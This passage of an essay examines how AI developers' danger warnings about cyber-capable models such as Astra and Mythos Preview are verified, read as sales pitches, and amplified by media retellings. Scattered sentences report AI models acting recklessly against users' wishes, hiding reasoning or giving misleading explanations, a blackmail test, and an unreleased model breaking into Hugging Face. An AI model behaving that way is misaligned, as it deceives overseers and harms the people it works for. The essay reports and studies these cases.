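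Outside tests mostly supported the warning. Irregular, which worked with OpenAI on its evaluation, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 security challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and both of OpenAI's definitions of Critical involve hardened systems. Its results are therefore good evidence of a large jump in ability but weaker evidence for the Critical rating. Stronger support came in December, when the UK AI Security Institute reported that Astra had broken into its hardest simulated network with safeguards off.

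OpenAI released Astra within a month of the warning, and the headline of *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* (Fadilpašić, 2026) adds that the company "releases it anyway". A reader who remembered only "too dangerous" could reasonably wonder what had changed. OpenAI said its safeguards had improved. In OpenAI's own tests of attempts to get round the rules on cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol, and only a small group of testers initially had access to Astra's most advanced cyber features. The August announcement had listed new controls but no test that the safeguards had to pass before release. If the warning had included one, the release would have looked less like a change of mind.

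OpenAI's warning was an open hit in the terms of the nuclear experiment, at least as far as Astra's abilities are concerned. That doesn't prove the company chose a sensible threshold. If ten warnings are each issued at a 10% chance of danger and one comes true, that one was no better judged than the other nine. To judge the decision, outsiders would need to know how likely OpenAI thought the danger was on 7 August, which they couldn't learn from the phrase "cannot rule out".

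## Judging whether a warning is also a sales pitch

A developer that calls its model too dangerous for general release is also telling customers that the model is very capable, so some critics treat such warnings as advertising. Richard Seymour argues in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that insiders who talk of extinction are really claiming that their own work is supremely important and deserves unprecedented investment. Serazio takes a similar view in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026). Ingram reports in *Anthropic's new Mythos model* that David Sacks, the White House's "AI czar", accused Anthropic of using fear to win rules that would suit it.

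Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 is a good test of this view, because outsiders have since checked many of the company's claims.

### What Anthropic announced

Anthropic wrote in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that Mythos Preview could outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting security flaws in software. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic expected other models to reach this level soon and warned that the effects on economies, public safety and national security could be severe.

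It therefore gave the model only to organisations that would use it for defence. These were eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase, and more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. One partner, Amazon's cloud business AWS, published a product notice the same day. The notice, *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026), describes the model as "a fundamentally new model class".

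Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model was less alarming. It said that Anthropic's safety policy had not required the company to hold the model back, and that the company still considered catastrophic risks low. A company that only wanted to frighten people would have had little reason to publish that.

### The evidence on launch day

Anthropic's security researchers published their evidence separately, in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). They described several flaws that the software's maintainers had already fixed, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in an operating system known for its security. They also compared Mythos Preview with Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, at turning known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts,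 and Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times.

They reported costs carefully. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost less than $50, but they pointed out that nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. The whole search of about a thousand runs cost just under $20,000.

Maintainers had fixed fewer than 1% of the flaws, so describing the others would have helped attackers. For some of these, Anthropic published a hash, a short code that is computed from a document but doesn't reveal its contents. When Anthropic releases the document, anyone can recompute the code to confirm that the text hasn't changed since April, but this doesn't prove that the flaw was serious. Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that some of their claims were hard to verify.

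The claim of "thousands" was partly an extrapolation. Contractors had checked 198 of the model's reports by hand and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of them.

### What holding the model back cost

Anthropic gave up general sales of its best model for about two months, until it launched Fable 5 in June. It also promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to groups that maintain or secure open-source software.

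The free use cost Anthropic less than the $100 million figure suggests, because that is what the usage would sell for. The company's revenue was running at about $30 billion a year, so even the full amount was little more than a day's sales. The credits also let large companies get used to a product they would later have to pay for. The sales lost by waiting are harder to estimate, but they were small if Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve everyone.

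In return, Anthropic got worldwide publicity and gave some of the world's largest companies a reason to work with it. Marcus writes in *The revenge of Claude Mythos* that its valuation leapt afterwards. The announcement may have contributed, but Anthropic's revenue had also more than tripled in the three months before it. By October, Anthropic had turned the restriction into an offer customers could apply for, giving vetted security professionals three tiers of access to its models' advanced cyber abilities, with fewer blocked requests.

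### Whether the flaws were real

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objected that Anthropic had not given a false-positive rate (the share of reported flaws that turn out not to be flaws) or compared the model with existing automated security tools. She said that withholding the model served Anthropic's "safety first" image while making it harder for experts to check the company's claims. Henry Ajder, who advises on AI, disagreed that this was "security theatre" and thought the claims looked substantial.

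Other critics found the numbers poorly supported. *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, a post on the security blog flyingpenguin, points out that the 244-page system card contains no count of vulnerabilities. The Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super-hacker, it's a sales pitch* objects that the claim of thousands of vulnerabilities relied on just 198 manual reviews.

Khlaaf's complaint about the missing rate was fair in April. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026) supplied one on 22 May. By then the model had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and rated 6,202 of its findings as high or critical in severity. Reviewers, mostly from six outside security firms working with Anthropic, had checked 1,752 of these. They judged that 1,587 (90.6%) were real flaws and that 1,094 (62.4%) deserved a high or critical rating. If the unchecked findings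 are similar, about 3,900 of the 6,202 are that serious, so "thousands" was correct. However, the model had overrated more than a third of the findings that reviewers checked.

These results also show the problem with the 198 reviews, which weren't a random sample because Anthropic sent its most severe findings to the reviewers first. A random sample of that size would have been large enough, with a margin of error of about four percentage points. The later results were worse even though the test was easier in one respect, since a flaw downgraded from critical to high still counted as confirmed.

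The software's maintainers were harsher still. About five months after the launch, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) examined Anthropic's public ledger of findings. Among flaws rated by both the model and the maintainers, the model rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers gave only 51.3% those ratings. Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, a widely used data-transfer program, received five findings, one of which was a real vulnerability.

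Garrity also noticed that Anthropic had withdrawn 245 findings while maintainers had fixed only 202, and questioned the company's claim that 91.4% of its findings were real. Comparing those two counts can mislead, because a maintainer can dismiss a bad report in an hour, while repairing a real flaw may take weeks. Withdrawals made up 9% of the ledger's 2,736 entries but more than half of the settled cases, and their final share will probably fall between those figures. Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 fixed flaws, but its ledger listed only 202. Garrity works for a company that sells vulnerability information, and so has a commercial interest too, but anyone can repeat these counts.

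### Whether the model was a leap

The day after the announcement, the cognitive scientist and AI critic Gary Marcus called the model "incrementally better" than recent ones. In *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*, he accepted that it showed a need for better regulation and security, but felt "that we were played".

The computer scientist Cal Newport agreed. In *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, he noted that security researchers had worried about this skill for years, and that Anthropic had earlier credited Opus 4.6 with finding more than 500 flaws. Opus had scored 66.6% on a well-known security benchmark and Mythos Preview scored 83.1%, which Newport considered solid but incremental progress. He suggested that Mythos might be little more than Opus tuned for a few benchmarks, and advised people to discount AI companies' claims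 almost entirely until someone independent had verified them.

The model's failures on that benchmark fell by half, from 33.4% to 16.9%, although a gain of 16.5 points can look small. In April, the UK AI Security Institute published independent results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, the institute's 32-step simulated attack, which it finished in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. Completing the attack matters more to an attacker than this moderate improvement in the average.

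In May, a newer version of the model completed the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts and a second, previously unsolved one in 3 of 10, according to *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026). AISI had estimated in February that AI models' cyber abilities were doubling every 4.7 months. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both substantially exceeded that trend. "Incremental" was therefore too dismissive, but GPT-5.5's result also means that Anthropic's model was not the only one at this level for long, as the company had predicted.

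Anthropic's May update gave a concrete example. Mythos Preview had found a flaw in wolfSSL, an open-source cryptography library that billions of devices use, and built an attack that would let someone forge the certificates websites use to prove their identity. A criminal could have used a forged certificate to make a fake bank website look genuine. The flaw had been fixed before the update, and Anthropic gave its number in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, CVE-2026-5194, and promised a full technical analysis.

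The wolfSSL flaw makes it hard to argue that Mythos was merely tuned for benchmarks. It is also the kind of flaw the April warning was about, in real software that many people depended on. But Anthropic chose the example, and one success is little evidence of how often the model could do the same.

Newport's advice to wait for verification would have worked well for a newspaper columnist, who had to wait only days or weeks for AISI's test. It suits a bank's security staff less well, because installing updates sooner is much less trouble than dealing with a break-in. Even an unverified claim from a company with a motive to exaggerate may be enough to justify it.

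### Whether cheaper models could do the same

Marcus also argued that freely available models could already do a fair amount of what Mythos could. The evidence came from the security company Aisle, which replicated many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller, cheaper models, according to Schneier's *Mythos and Cybersecurity*.

Aisle's models had an easier job because the company gave each one the faulty piece of code directly, often with a hint about what to look for. A reader pointed this out in a comment on Newport's article, quoting Aisle's own account. Aisle acknowledged that its results were an upper limit on what the models would achieve if they had to search a whole program unaided. The reader also noticed that two of Newport's independent confirmations, from Aisle and the head of Hugging Face, were the same experiment.

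Anthropic's main concern was the model's ability to turn flaws into complete attacks, rather than just find them, according to *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026). A model that can recognise a flaw when someone points to it may still be unable to exploit it.

Bruce Schneier, a well-known security expert, went further in June. His *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) called the announcement "a fantastic PR move" and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. A commenter replied that he couldn't know this without the data he was criticising Anthropic for withholding. In the closest thing to a direct comparison, Anthropic reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 in an earlier version.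 The two versions may have had different numbers of flaws, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap, so Schneier had better grounds for requesting more data than for denying that Mythos was better.

### How immediate the threat was

Marcus's objection to the test conditions has held up best. In the Firefox comparison, Anthropic turned off the browser's sandbox, a barrier that confines hostile code. Both models faced the same conditions, so the jump from two successes to 181 is good evidence of progress. It is much weaker evidence that someone using the model could take over an ordinary person's computer. Carlini's team reported a separate attack that escaped a browser's sandbox, but outsiders couldn't check it in April.

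AISI's first results supported Marcus here too. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but couldn't tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. Ingram takes the threat more seriously, partly because the US Treasury secretary and the chairman of the Federal Reserve called an emergency meeting with bankers. But those officials may have been responding to Anthropic's own claims, in which case their alarm isn't independent evidence.

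Shannon Vallor, a philosopher of technology at the University of Edinburgh, objected instead that warnings like this leave the public feeling powerless. Testing the model can't settle that objection, because it concerns how the company presented the danger. In its announcement, Anthropic told ordinary readers that systems they depend on were full of serious flaws and that a group of large companies was dealing with the problem. It could have added that the most useful thing readers could do was install updates promptly. AISI gave organisations that advice, and Anthropic gave it to software users in May.

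### The release in June and the GPT-2 precedent

On 22 May, Anthropic wrote that nobody, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to release a model of this class to the public. It released one in June, a change quick enough to invite suspicion, and Marcus accused the company of repeating a routine of "scare, hype, release".

But Anthropic had announced in April that it intended to build safeguards and then release models of this class. Fable 5, a later model that it sold to the public in June, blocked many cyber requests. Anthropic wrote in Fable 5's system card that breaking the cyber safeguards was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". The release is therefore compatible with the warning if the safeguards are as good as the company believed.

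Marcus traced the routine back to GPT-2, a text-writing model OpenAI announced in February 2019. Several people behind that announcement later moved to Anthropic, including its chief executive, Dario Amodei. OpenAI feared that people would use the full model to write fake news, impersonate others and automate abuse and spam, so it first released a much smaller version, then larger ones in stages. Some researchers accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger for publicity, and complained that they couldn't check its results without the full model.

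OpenAI released the full version that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then two recent graduates had built and published a comparable model, so further delay would have achieved little.

The feared wave of GPT-2 propaganda never came, and in that sense the warning was a false alarm. But OpenAI had presented the danger as a possibility, and it used the delay before the full release to study misuse with outside researchers. They found that people often considered the model's text credible and that extremists could adapt the model for their own use. OpenAI also built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's output, though it cautioned that this wasn't accurate enough to rely on alone. Later language models did make persuasive fake text cheap to produce, so the problem OpenAI identified was real, but GPT-2 was probably too weak to cause much of it.

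Ingram recounts an older comparison from Jimmy Wales, a founder of Wikipedia. In 1995 people warned that releasing SATAN, a program for finding weak points in computer networks, would be like mailing automatic rifles to 5,000 random addresses. The predicted harm did not follow. Precedents like these are a reason to start out sceptical, but they can't show whether a particular browser flaw exists.

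### Whether the companies believe it

*AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) disputes the wider charge that companies invented the talk of AI danger. In 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, Amodei was debating the risk that superintelligence would destroy humanity. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics without company ties, over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. Some of the strongest warnings also come from people who gave up a lot of money by leaving these companies.

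This is strong evidence that many executives are sincere, but weaker evidence about any single announcement, because an executive who fears AI can still approve a launch post that opens with the most impressive example.

### Questions to ask about a warning

Readers can check what a company published and what it gave up, even though they can't observe its motives. The table applies five such checks to the two models.

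| Question | GPT-2 in 2019 | Mythos Preview in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Did the company make specific claims that someone could prove wrong? | Mostly not. Its fears were about what people might do with the model. | Yes, but outsiders could inspect only the few flaws that maintainers had fixed. |
| Did it give the denominators? | Partly. It stated how many tries some of its sample texts had taken. | Partly at launch. It added the number of false positives six weeks later. |
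| Did the warning cost it anything? | It lost few sales, because it had little to sell. | It lost about two months of general sales, but gained publicity and partners. |
| Could outsiders repeat the results? | Yes, within months, by building a similar model. | Yes. A government institute tested the model the same month, but most researchers had no access. |
| Would it give the same warning if that hurt sales? | Its conduct gives little evidence either way. | It did publish unflattering dangers, but less prominently. |

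The last question is the hardest to answer, but it helps to look for dangers that make a product less attractive. Anthropic reported that on rare occasions Mythos Preview took reckless actions its users hadn't wanted, and it called some of them very concerning. This behaviour gives customers no reason to buy the model, so the system card's long discussion of it is evidence of candour. However, the launch post focused on the model's skill at hacking and left the recklessness to the system card, where far fewer people would read about it.

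### How a warning can be true and profitable

Ingram thinks Anthropic oversells its models to justify its valuation, but that Mythos could still be as dangerous as the company claimed. Both can be true, because a model that finds flaws for a bank's security team can also find them for a thief.

The profit does make the warning weaker evidence. Suppose one new model in five is really dangerous, and a company warns about 90% of the dangerous ones. If false alarms cost it sales, it might also warn about 5% of the harmless ones. Hearing a warning should then raise a listener's estimate of the danger from 20% to 82%. If warnings attract customers, the company might warn about 60% of the harmless ones, and the same warning should raise the estimate only to 27%. (All these rates are invented.)

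Outsiders' test results don't lose value in this way. AISI's finding that Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack in 3 of 10 attempts would mean the same whether Anthropic had published its warning out of fear or greed. Marcus argues in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* that without government oversight nobody can separate justified alarm from advertising. Even with oversight, officials may never learn a company's motives, but they can find out whether its model does what the company claims. A hospital deciding whether to replace its old software needs that information much more than it needs to know the motive.

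## Planning for how others will retell the announcement

A hospital manager will probably hear about a new model's dangers from a reporter, a supplier or a colleague, rather than from the developer's post. Each of those people decides what to repeat and how to put it. The warning may sound much worse than the developer intended by the time it reaches the hospital, or it may never arrive because nobody thought it worth passing on.

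### How a risk grows as people pass it on

In *The Social Amplification of Risk*, Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) wanted to explain why some hazards that experts considered minor caused enormous public reactions. They compared society to a stereo receiver, which can turn a signal up or down. A signal is any information about a hazard, whether people experience the hazard themselves or hear about it. They used the term "amplification stations" for everyone who relays signals, including the scientist who assesses a risk, the institution that manages it, journalists, campaign groups, public agencies and friends.

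Each station can change a message when interpreting it and again when rewording it. A message may contain facts, conclusions, value judgements and symbols. For example, someone might report the fact that a model completed a simulated attack in 3 of 10 attempts, conclude that it threatens small companies, judge that nobody should sell it, and use the symbol "super-hacker" to describe it. Kasperson and colleagues thought that adding or removing symbols might be the most powerful way to change a message.

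They divided the process into two stages, the spread of information and people's response to it. In the first, they expected concern to grow with the amount of coverage (even if it is accurate), open disagreement among experts, drama, and frightening associations such as mushroom clouds. In the second, people interpret the news using rules of thumb and their own values, political groups take up the issue, and a place or product may acquire a stigma.

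These responses can in turn cause lost sales, new regulations and distrust of similar technologies. When Switzerland recalled 200 tons of Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese because of bacteria, rival French cheesemakers celebrated at first, but worldwide consumption of the cheese from all producers then fell by more than 25%. A scandal at one AI developer could similarly drive customers away from its competitors.

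A reaction can also increase the physical danger. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, whose radiation probably killed nobody, operators around the world shut down and restarted their reactors more often for safety checks. Shutting down and restarting are by far the riskiest phases of running a reactor.

### Why some events look like signs of worse to come

A train crash that kills many people may cause little disturbance beyond their families and friends, because people think they understand trains. A small accident at a nuclear reactor can alarm a whole country if it suggests that the managers don't understand or control the technology. Kasperson's team called this the event's signal value. Few people know how a frontier model works, so even a minor incident could plausibly have high signal value.

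The team listed some events that might carry such a message. People may conclude that managers are hiding something if an official resigns on grounds of conscience, or that nobody understands the hazard if scientists argue over a study's validity. Both kinds of event have happened in AI, with Coxon's resignation from Anthropic and the dispute over how many of Mythos Preview's reported flaws were real.

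Another item on the list is that when regulators announce that a contaminant in drinking water is a very low risk compared with others, people may conclude that the regulators don't care about those it will harm. A developer could offend people in the same way by calling the risk from its model small compared with, say, the risk from driving. The items on the list are the researchers' expectations, not experimental results.

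### Dangers that few people talk about

The same process can make a danger seem smaller, which researchers call attenuation. The 1988 examples were indoor radon, smoking, driving without a seat belt, and aflatoxins, which are highly carcinogenic substances sometimes found in peanut butter. The public took relatively little interest in these dangers, though all were well documented. Some attenuation is necessary, because nobody could cope with worrying about every hazard they meet. But people who underestimate a danger take too few precautions.

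An organisation can understate a risk before any journalist hears about it. In 1984 the US Environmental Protection Agency was dealing with ethylene dibromide, a chemical farmers used to fumigate soil and grain. The public was worried about contaminated food and groundwater, so the agency concentrated on those, although it knew leaded petrol was also a significant source of exposure. Politicians, reporters and the public therefore heard about cancer risks from food and water but not from the air. An AI developer could make the same mistake by testing mainly for the dangers already in the news.

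Attenuation can also last for years. *The social amplification of risk framework* (Kasperson, Webler and colleagues, 2022) describes research on opioid addiction in the United States, where muted responses to growing warning signs before 2011 let the problem become a national emergency. The opioid researchers found the framework useful for organising the history but thought it neglected economic incentives. That gap is serious for AI because the company best placed to notice a danger also profits from the product.

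In *Media amplification under the floodlight*, Bryce, Dowling and colleagues (2025) analysed 271,854 US news articles published between 2000 and 2021 and found that COVID-19 crowded out news of other risks. A worrying test result published during a pandemic may get little attention even if the developer hid nothing.

People may also prefer to pass on good news at first. *Individual and collective learning in groups facing danger* describes an experiment in which players in a network could send one another signals of safety or danger before a possible "disaster". When a disaster was coming, false signals of safety spread further than true warnings in the first round. In later rounds the warnings spread further, perhaps because the players had learned from experience. The public has had little experience of AI disasters, so it may still respond more like players in the first round.

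Models that a company uses only internally fit much of this description. People outside the company can't buy, review or complain about them, and there is no launch for the press to cover. Almost all information about them has to come from the developer or its staff. Anthropic and OpenAI employees have debated whether to keep future frontier models internal permanently, which would make this normal for the most powerful models.

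But anyone could look up the facts about radon, while most facts about internal models are unavailable, as Casar's unanswered question about escapes from containers shows. The pesticide case is a closer match, because the filtering happened at the source. Still, the public has heard about some internal models. Anthropic disclosed the existence of Model 2 in August, and an unreleased OpenAI model's break-in at Hugging Face made headlines in the summer. Whether the public worries too little about such models depends on how dangerous they are, which outsiders can't easily find out.

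### Passing a balanced text down a chain

Two teams have tested what happens to a message when people pass it on, as in the children's game of telephone. In *Bad News Has Wings*, Jagiello and Hills (2018) recruited 154 people, mostly in their early twenties, for 14 chains. Seven chains dealt with nuclear energy, a "high-dread" topic, or one that people associate with uncontrollable, fatal and catastrophic harm. The other seven dealt with food additives, which people dread less.

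The first person in each chain read four articles, about 1,500 words in all, which together gave a balanced account of benefits and dangers. That person wrote a message for the second, who saw only the message and wrote another for the third, and so on. After the fifth person, the chain split into two branches of three people each. The sixth person received the fifth person's message and the original articles in one branch, but only the message in the other.

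Across all positions, 74% of statements in the nuclear chains were negative, compared with 65% in the food chains. After taking part, participants rated both topics as more dangerous, by an average of 13 points on a 100-point scale.

Showing people the original articles again made their messages more accurate but did not improve the tone. The sixth person distorted 20% of statements after rereading the articles, compared with 61% without rereading them. But in the nuclear chains, the sixth person's message was still more negative than the first person's, even after rereading. Jagiello and Hills suspect that these participants picked out the negative facts that agreed with the message they had just received. Seven chains per topic may have been too few to detect a modest improvement in tone.

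The researchers also conclude that messages turn negative faster when the topic is dreaded, but their figures support this only weakly. Negativity rose clearly along the nuclear chains and showed no clear trend along the food chains, yet a direct comparison found no reliable difference between the two trends.

In the earlier experiment, *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains* (2015), Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier used chains of ten people and a single topic, a controversial antibacterial agent. As people passed the messages along, the messages became shorter, less accurate, less alike and more negative. In both experiments, people lost detail and kept the bad news. Jagiello and Hills also compared topics and tested whether the original text could undo these changes.

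The slant isn't inevitable, though. *Acute Stress Reduces the Social Amplification of Risk Perception*, a follow-up that reused Moussaïd's articles, found that stressed participants were less concerned about the risk and played it down when they passed it on. People who already knew something about nuclear power or food additives changed their opinions less after reading a negative message.

AI announcements probably fall into both of the categories that Jagiello and Hills used. A finding that a model could help to make a weapon resembles nuclear power, while a finding that it makes mistakes in spreadsheets is closer to food additives. But most participants had heard about Chernobyl long before the experiment, so some of the negativity may have come from years of earlier retelling, which a new finding about an unfamiliar model would not have had.

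### Whether there is a true risk to distort

Both teams knew what the first person had read, so they could measure how far later messages strayed from it. But researchers who call the public reaction to a real hazard "amplified" seem to assume they know how big a reaction would be right. The sociologists Rip and Rayner made this objection in 1988. The James Hutton Institute's *It was like the Titanic*, a blog post by a risk researcher, repeats it, using the Zika virus as an example. Researchers can count mentions of Zika on Twitter but have no way to decide how many are too many.

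Kasperson's team explicitly denied that there is a "true" risk for society to distort. But they introduced their framework to explain strong reactions to risks that experts considered minor, so in practice expert opinion became the standard for judging those reactions. Some later researchers avoid this problem by studying how groups come to see one another's reactions as excessive, without deciding who is right.

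Expert opinion was a usable standard for judging news coverage of nuclear accidents, but it is much less usable for AI because the experts disagree so widely. Many AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of human extinction or a similar disaster, and many others think it less likely. A newspaper that uses the word "horror" is being reasonable if the chance really is 10%, but is spreading hysteria if it is one in a million.

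A developer that dismisses its critics as victims of amplification is assuming that its own estimate of the risk is correct. The blog post makes a similar point about politics, where calling a risk amplified discredits the people who worry about it, and calling it attenuated is a way to demand action. Comparing a retelling with the original message is safer, because anyone can do it without knowing the true risk.

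### An Axios report and two retellings

Early on 24 November 2026, Axios published *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), which reported that many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models at Anthropic and OpenAI could be safely released. It cited more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, and others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

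Axios's own headline had already described the models as "too powerful to ever release". The word "ever" goes further than the article, in which the insiders who expected a fix presumably expected a release too.

Raw Story's *Horror spreads as AI staffers secretly terrified* (2026) appeared about five hours later, and TMZ's *Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Worried Models Becoming Too Powerful to Ever Release* (2026) followed about an hour after that. Both credited and linked to Axios.

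| Change | What Axios reported | What the retelling did |
|---|---|---|
| Added | Employees "fear" that the models are unsafe. | Raw Story's headline has "horror" and "secretly terrified", and its article quotes a senator who called the alarm "nearly universal". |
| Sharpened | The companies have struggled to make the models safe enough. | TMZ wrote that they have been unable to. |
| Sharpened | The most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or give misleading explanations. | TMZ wrote that it is impossible to know what the AI is thinking. |
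| Lost | Some insiders believe the problem is fixable. | TMZ left this out, and so did Raw Story's summary of the report. |
| Lost | Both companies replied. | TMZ left out the replies. |
| Softened | "Many" employees doubt that the models can be released safely. | TMZ wrote that "some" think the models should never come out. |
| Changed | Employees think executives are out of touch with the risks. | TMZ reported this, but concluded that "industry leaders are seriously concerned". |

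Most, but not all, of the changes made the story more alarming. TMZ's "some" is weaker than "many", and a reader who remembers only its last line might feel reassured that the people in charge are taking the matter seriously. That line has some basis, because Axios also quoted warnings from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and from Anthropic's alignment lead. But it credits the executives with a worry that the sources accused them of lacking.

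One researcher had told Axios that models would be able to trick people "if" companies went on making them much smarter. Raw Story quoted the whole sentence, including that important condition. Its body text is fairly faithful, and most of the alarm comes from the headline and the reactions. Several reactions came from politicians and activists who wanted Congress to act. This second stage of amplification had begun the same morning.

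The writers at both outlets had the original report in front of them, like the participants who reread the articles in Jagiello and Hills's experiment, and still selected and sharpened details. A single news story can't show how often this happens, but it does show which parts were easy to lose. TMZ left out both companies' replies, which came near the end of the Axios report under the heading "For the record". Anthropic's reply was the more informative. It warned that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back models even if doing so hurt it.

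Sceptical readers could also take the story as self-promotion, as critics did with Mythos Preview. That is less plausible here than for a launch post, because the sources feared that executives would put profit before safety, and some wanted to stop training altogether. But employees who own shares in their company gain if investors think it has an extraordinary unreleased model. Most retellings don't include enough about the sources for readers to weigh these possibilities.

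### What AI coverage does to readers

Critics often blame exaggerated ideas about AI on wording that makes software sound human. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this with 815 people in the United States in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* Most read articles about language models or recommendation systems in one of two versions. For example, one version used the phrase "how they think and make the decisions they do" where the other used "the mechanisms behind them".

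The wording made little or no difference. The researchers compared people's opinions before and after reading. Their 13 measures included who is to blame for harm, whether people could lose control of AI and whether it will replace workers. The combined evidence favoured no meaningful effect on 12 of the measures and was inconclusive on the other.

A separate group of 97 people read unedited extracts about catastrophic dangers from AI. Afterward, they thought worse of AI's effect on society and had less confidence in safety testing, but they held users and developers about as responsible for harms as before. An article's claims therefore seem to matter more than whether it describes AI in human or mechanical terms. Hou and colleagues caution that describing AI in human terms might still have an effect over months of exposure.

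Other critics worry that talk of extinction distracts people from harms that AI already causes. *Big bang, low bar* discusses a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this idea in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants saw five headlines about either catastrophic risks, immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or benefits, while a control group saw none.

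The headlines about catastrophe made people rate AI as more capable of causing one, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They didn't consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, which every group considered more likely than a catastrophe. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe did rate the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference of borderline statistical significance. There was no such drop in the third and largest experiment.

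This is good evidence that readers can worry about both, at least just after seeing a few headlines. It doesn't show whether editors and legislators can attend to both, and much of the critics' fear is that they can't. The finding that COVID-19 displaced other risk news suggests that coverage of one danger can reduce coverage of another, even if readers still worry about both.

A developer may also wonder whether frightening coverage will drive customers away. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Media amplification, model source cues, and expectancy violation*, gave 491 people descriptions of an AI system for health questions. Those who read coverage focused on risks thought the system was riskier than those who read about benefits did, but on average they were no less willing to use it. None of the participants used the system, and they knew they were in an experiment, so the finding is weak evidence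 of what patients would do.

Advocacy groups want to know which messages cause the most concern. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people. They argue that concern rises when messages describe nearby harms, such as lost jobs and damaged mental health, while warnings of extinction have failed to mobilise people for long. They wanted to mobilise the public, so their test doesn't show how a developer can give people an accurate idea of the danger. But it suggests that a dull paragraph about jobs in a system card could attract more lasting attention than an alarming one about extinction.

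### What a writer can and cannot control

The writer of an announcement can't control the headlines, the audience's existing opinions, the other news of the day or how fast the story spreads. After doctors diagnosed the first Ebola case in the United States, Twitter posts about the disease rose from 100 to 6,000 a minute, and some soon falsely claimed that it spread through the air.

The writer does control the order and construction of the sentences. In the nuclear chains, each retelling dropped about 37% of the statements. Suppose a developer writes that its model broke into a test network, and adds in a separate sentence that the safeguards were off. If each retelling drops each sentence independently at that rate, each sentence has about a 25% chance (0.63³) of surviving three retellings. About three-quarters of the people who hear about the break-in at third hand will then not hear that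 the safeguards were off.

It is better to put a caveat in the same sentence as the claim, as in "With its safeguards off, the model broke into an undefended test network". People can still cut the opening phrase, but they have to rewrite the sentence to do it. Likewise, it is better to give a number and its denominator together, and to say in the same sentence as a rating that it covers only current models. Anthropic explained in its system card that the Claude Opus 4 blackmail test was fictional and deliberately extreme, but a headline writer could use "blackmail" without saying so.

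A writer can also leave out a vivid comparison that the evidence doesn't need. If a system card compares a model to a nuclear weapon, people will probably keep repeating that comparison after they have forgotten every figure in the document. Toning down the finding itself would be a mistake, because people would then understate a real danger in every retelling.

Briefing reporters, hospital security staff and others likely to pass on the news before the launch may help, since people who knew more about a topic were harder to sway. That finding is only a correlation, and a briefing by the developer could slant coverage in its favour. The briefing would be more useful if reporters could also talk to an outside evaluator. After the launch, the developer can keep answering questions where people are discussing the model. Kasperson and colleagues' 2022 review describes a modelling study in which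 misinformation grew when government health offices stayed off social media.

A developer can also test a draft before publishing it by asking eight people who don't work on AI to rewrite it in turn, each working from memory of the previous person's version. The developer can then compare the last version with the original. If the eighth person writes that the model can hack any company, the developer can check where the conditions on that claim were dropped, and move them within the draft.

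## Correcting earlier statements and disclosing failures

If a developer discovers that something it announced was wrong, or that one of its tests harmed somebody who hasn't noticed, people will compare what it says next with its earlier statements. Stephen Dorrell's 1996 statement about BSE would have alarmed people in any case, but it also contradicted years of official assurances that beef was safe.

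### How one mistake affects other claims

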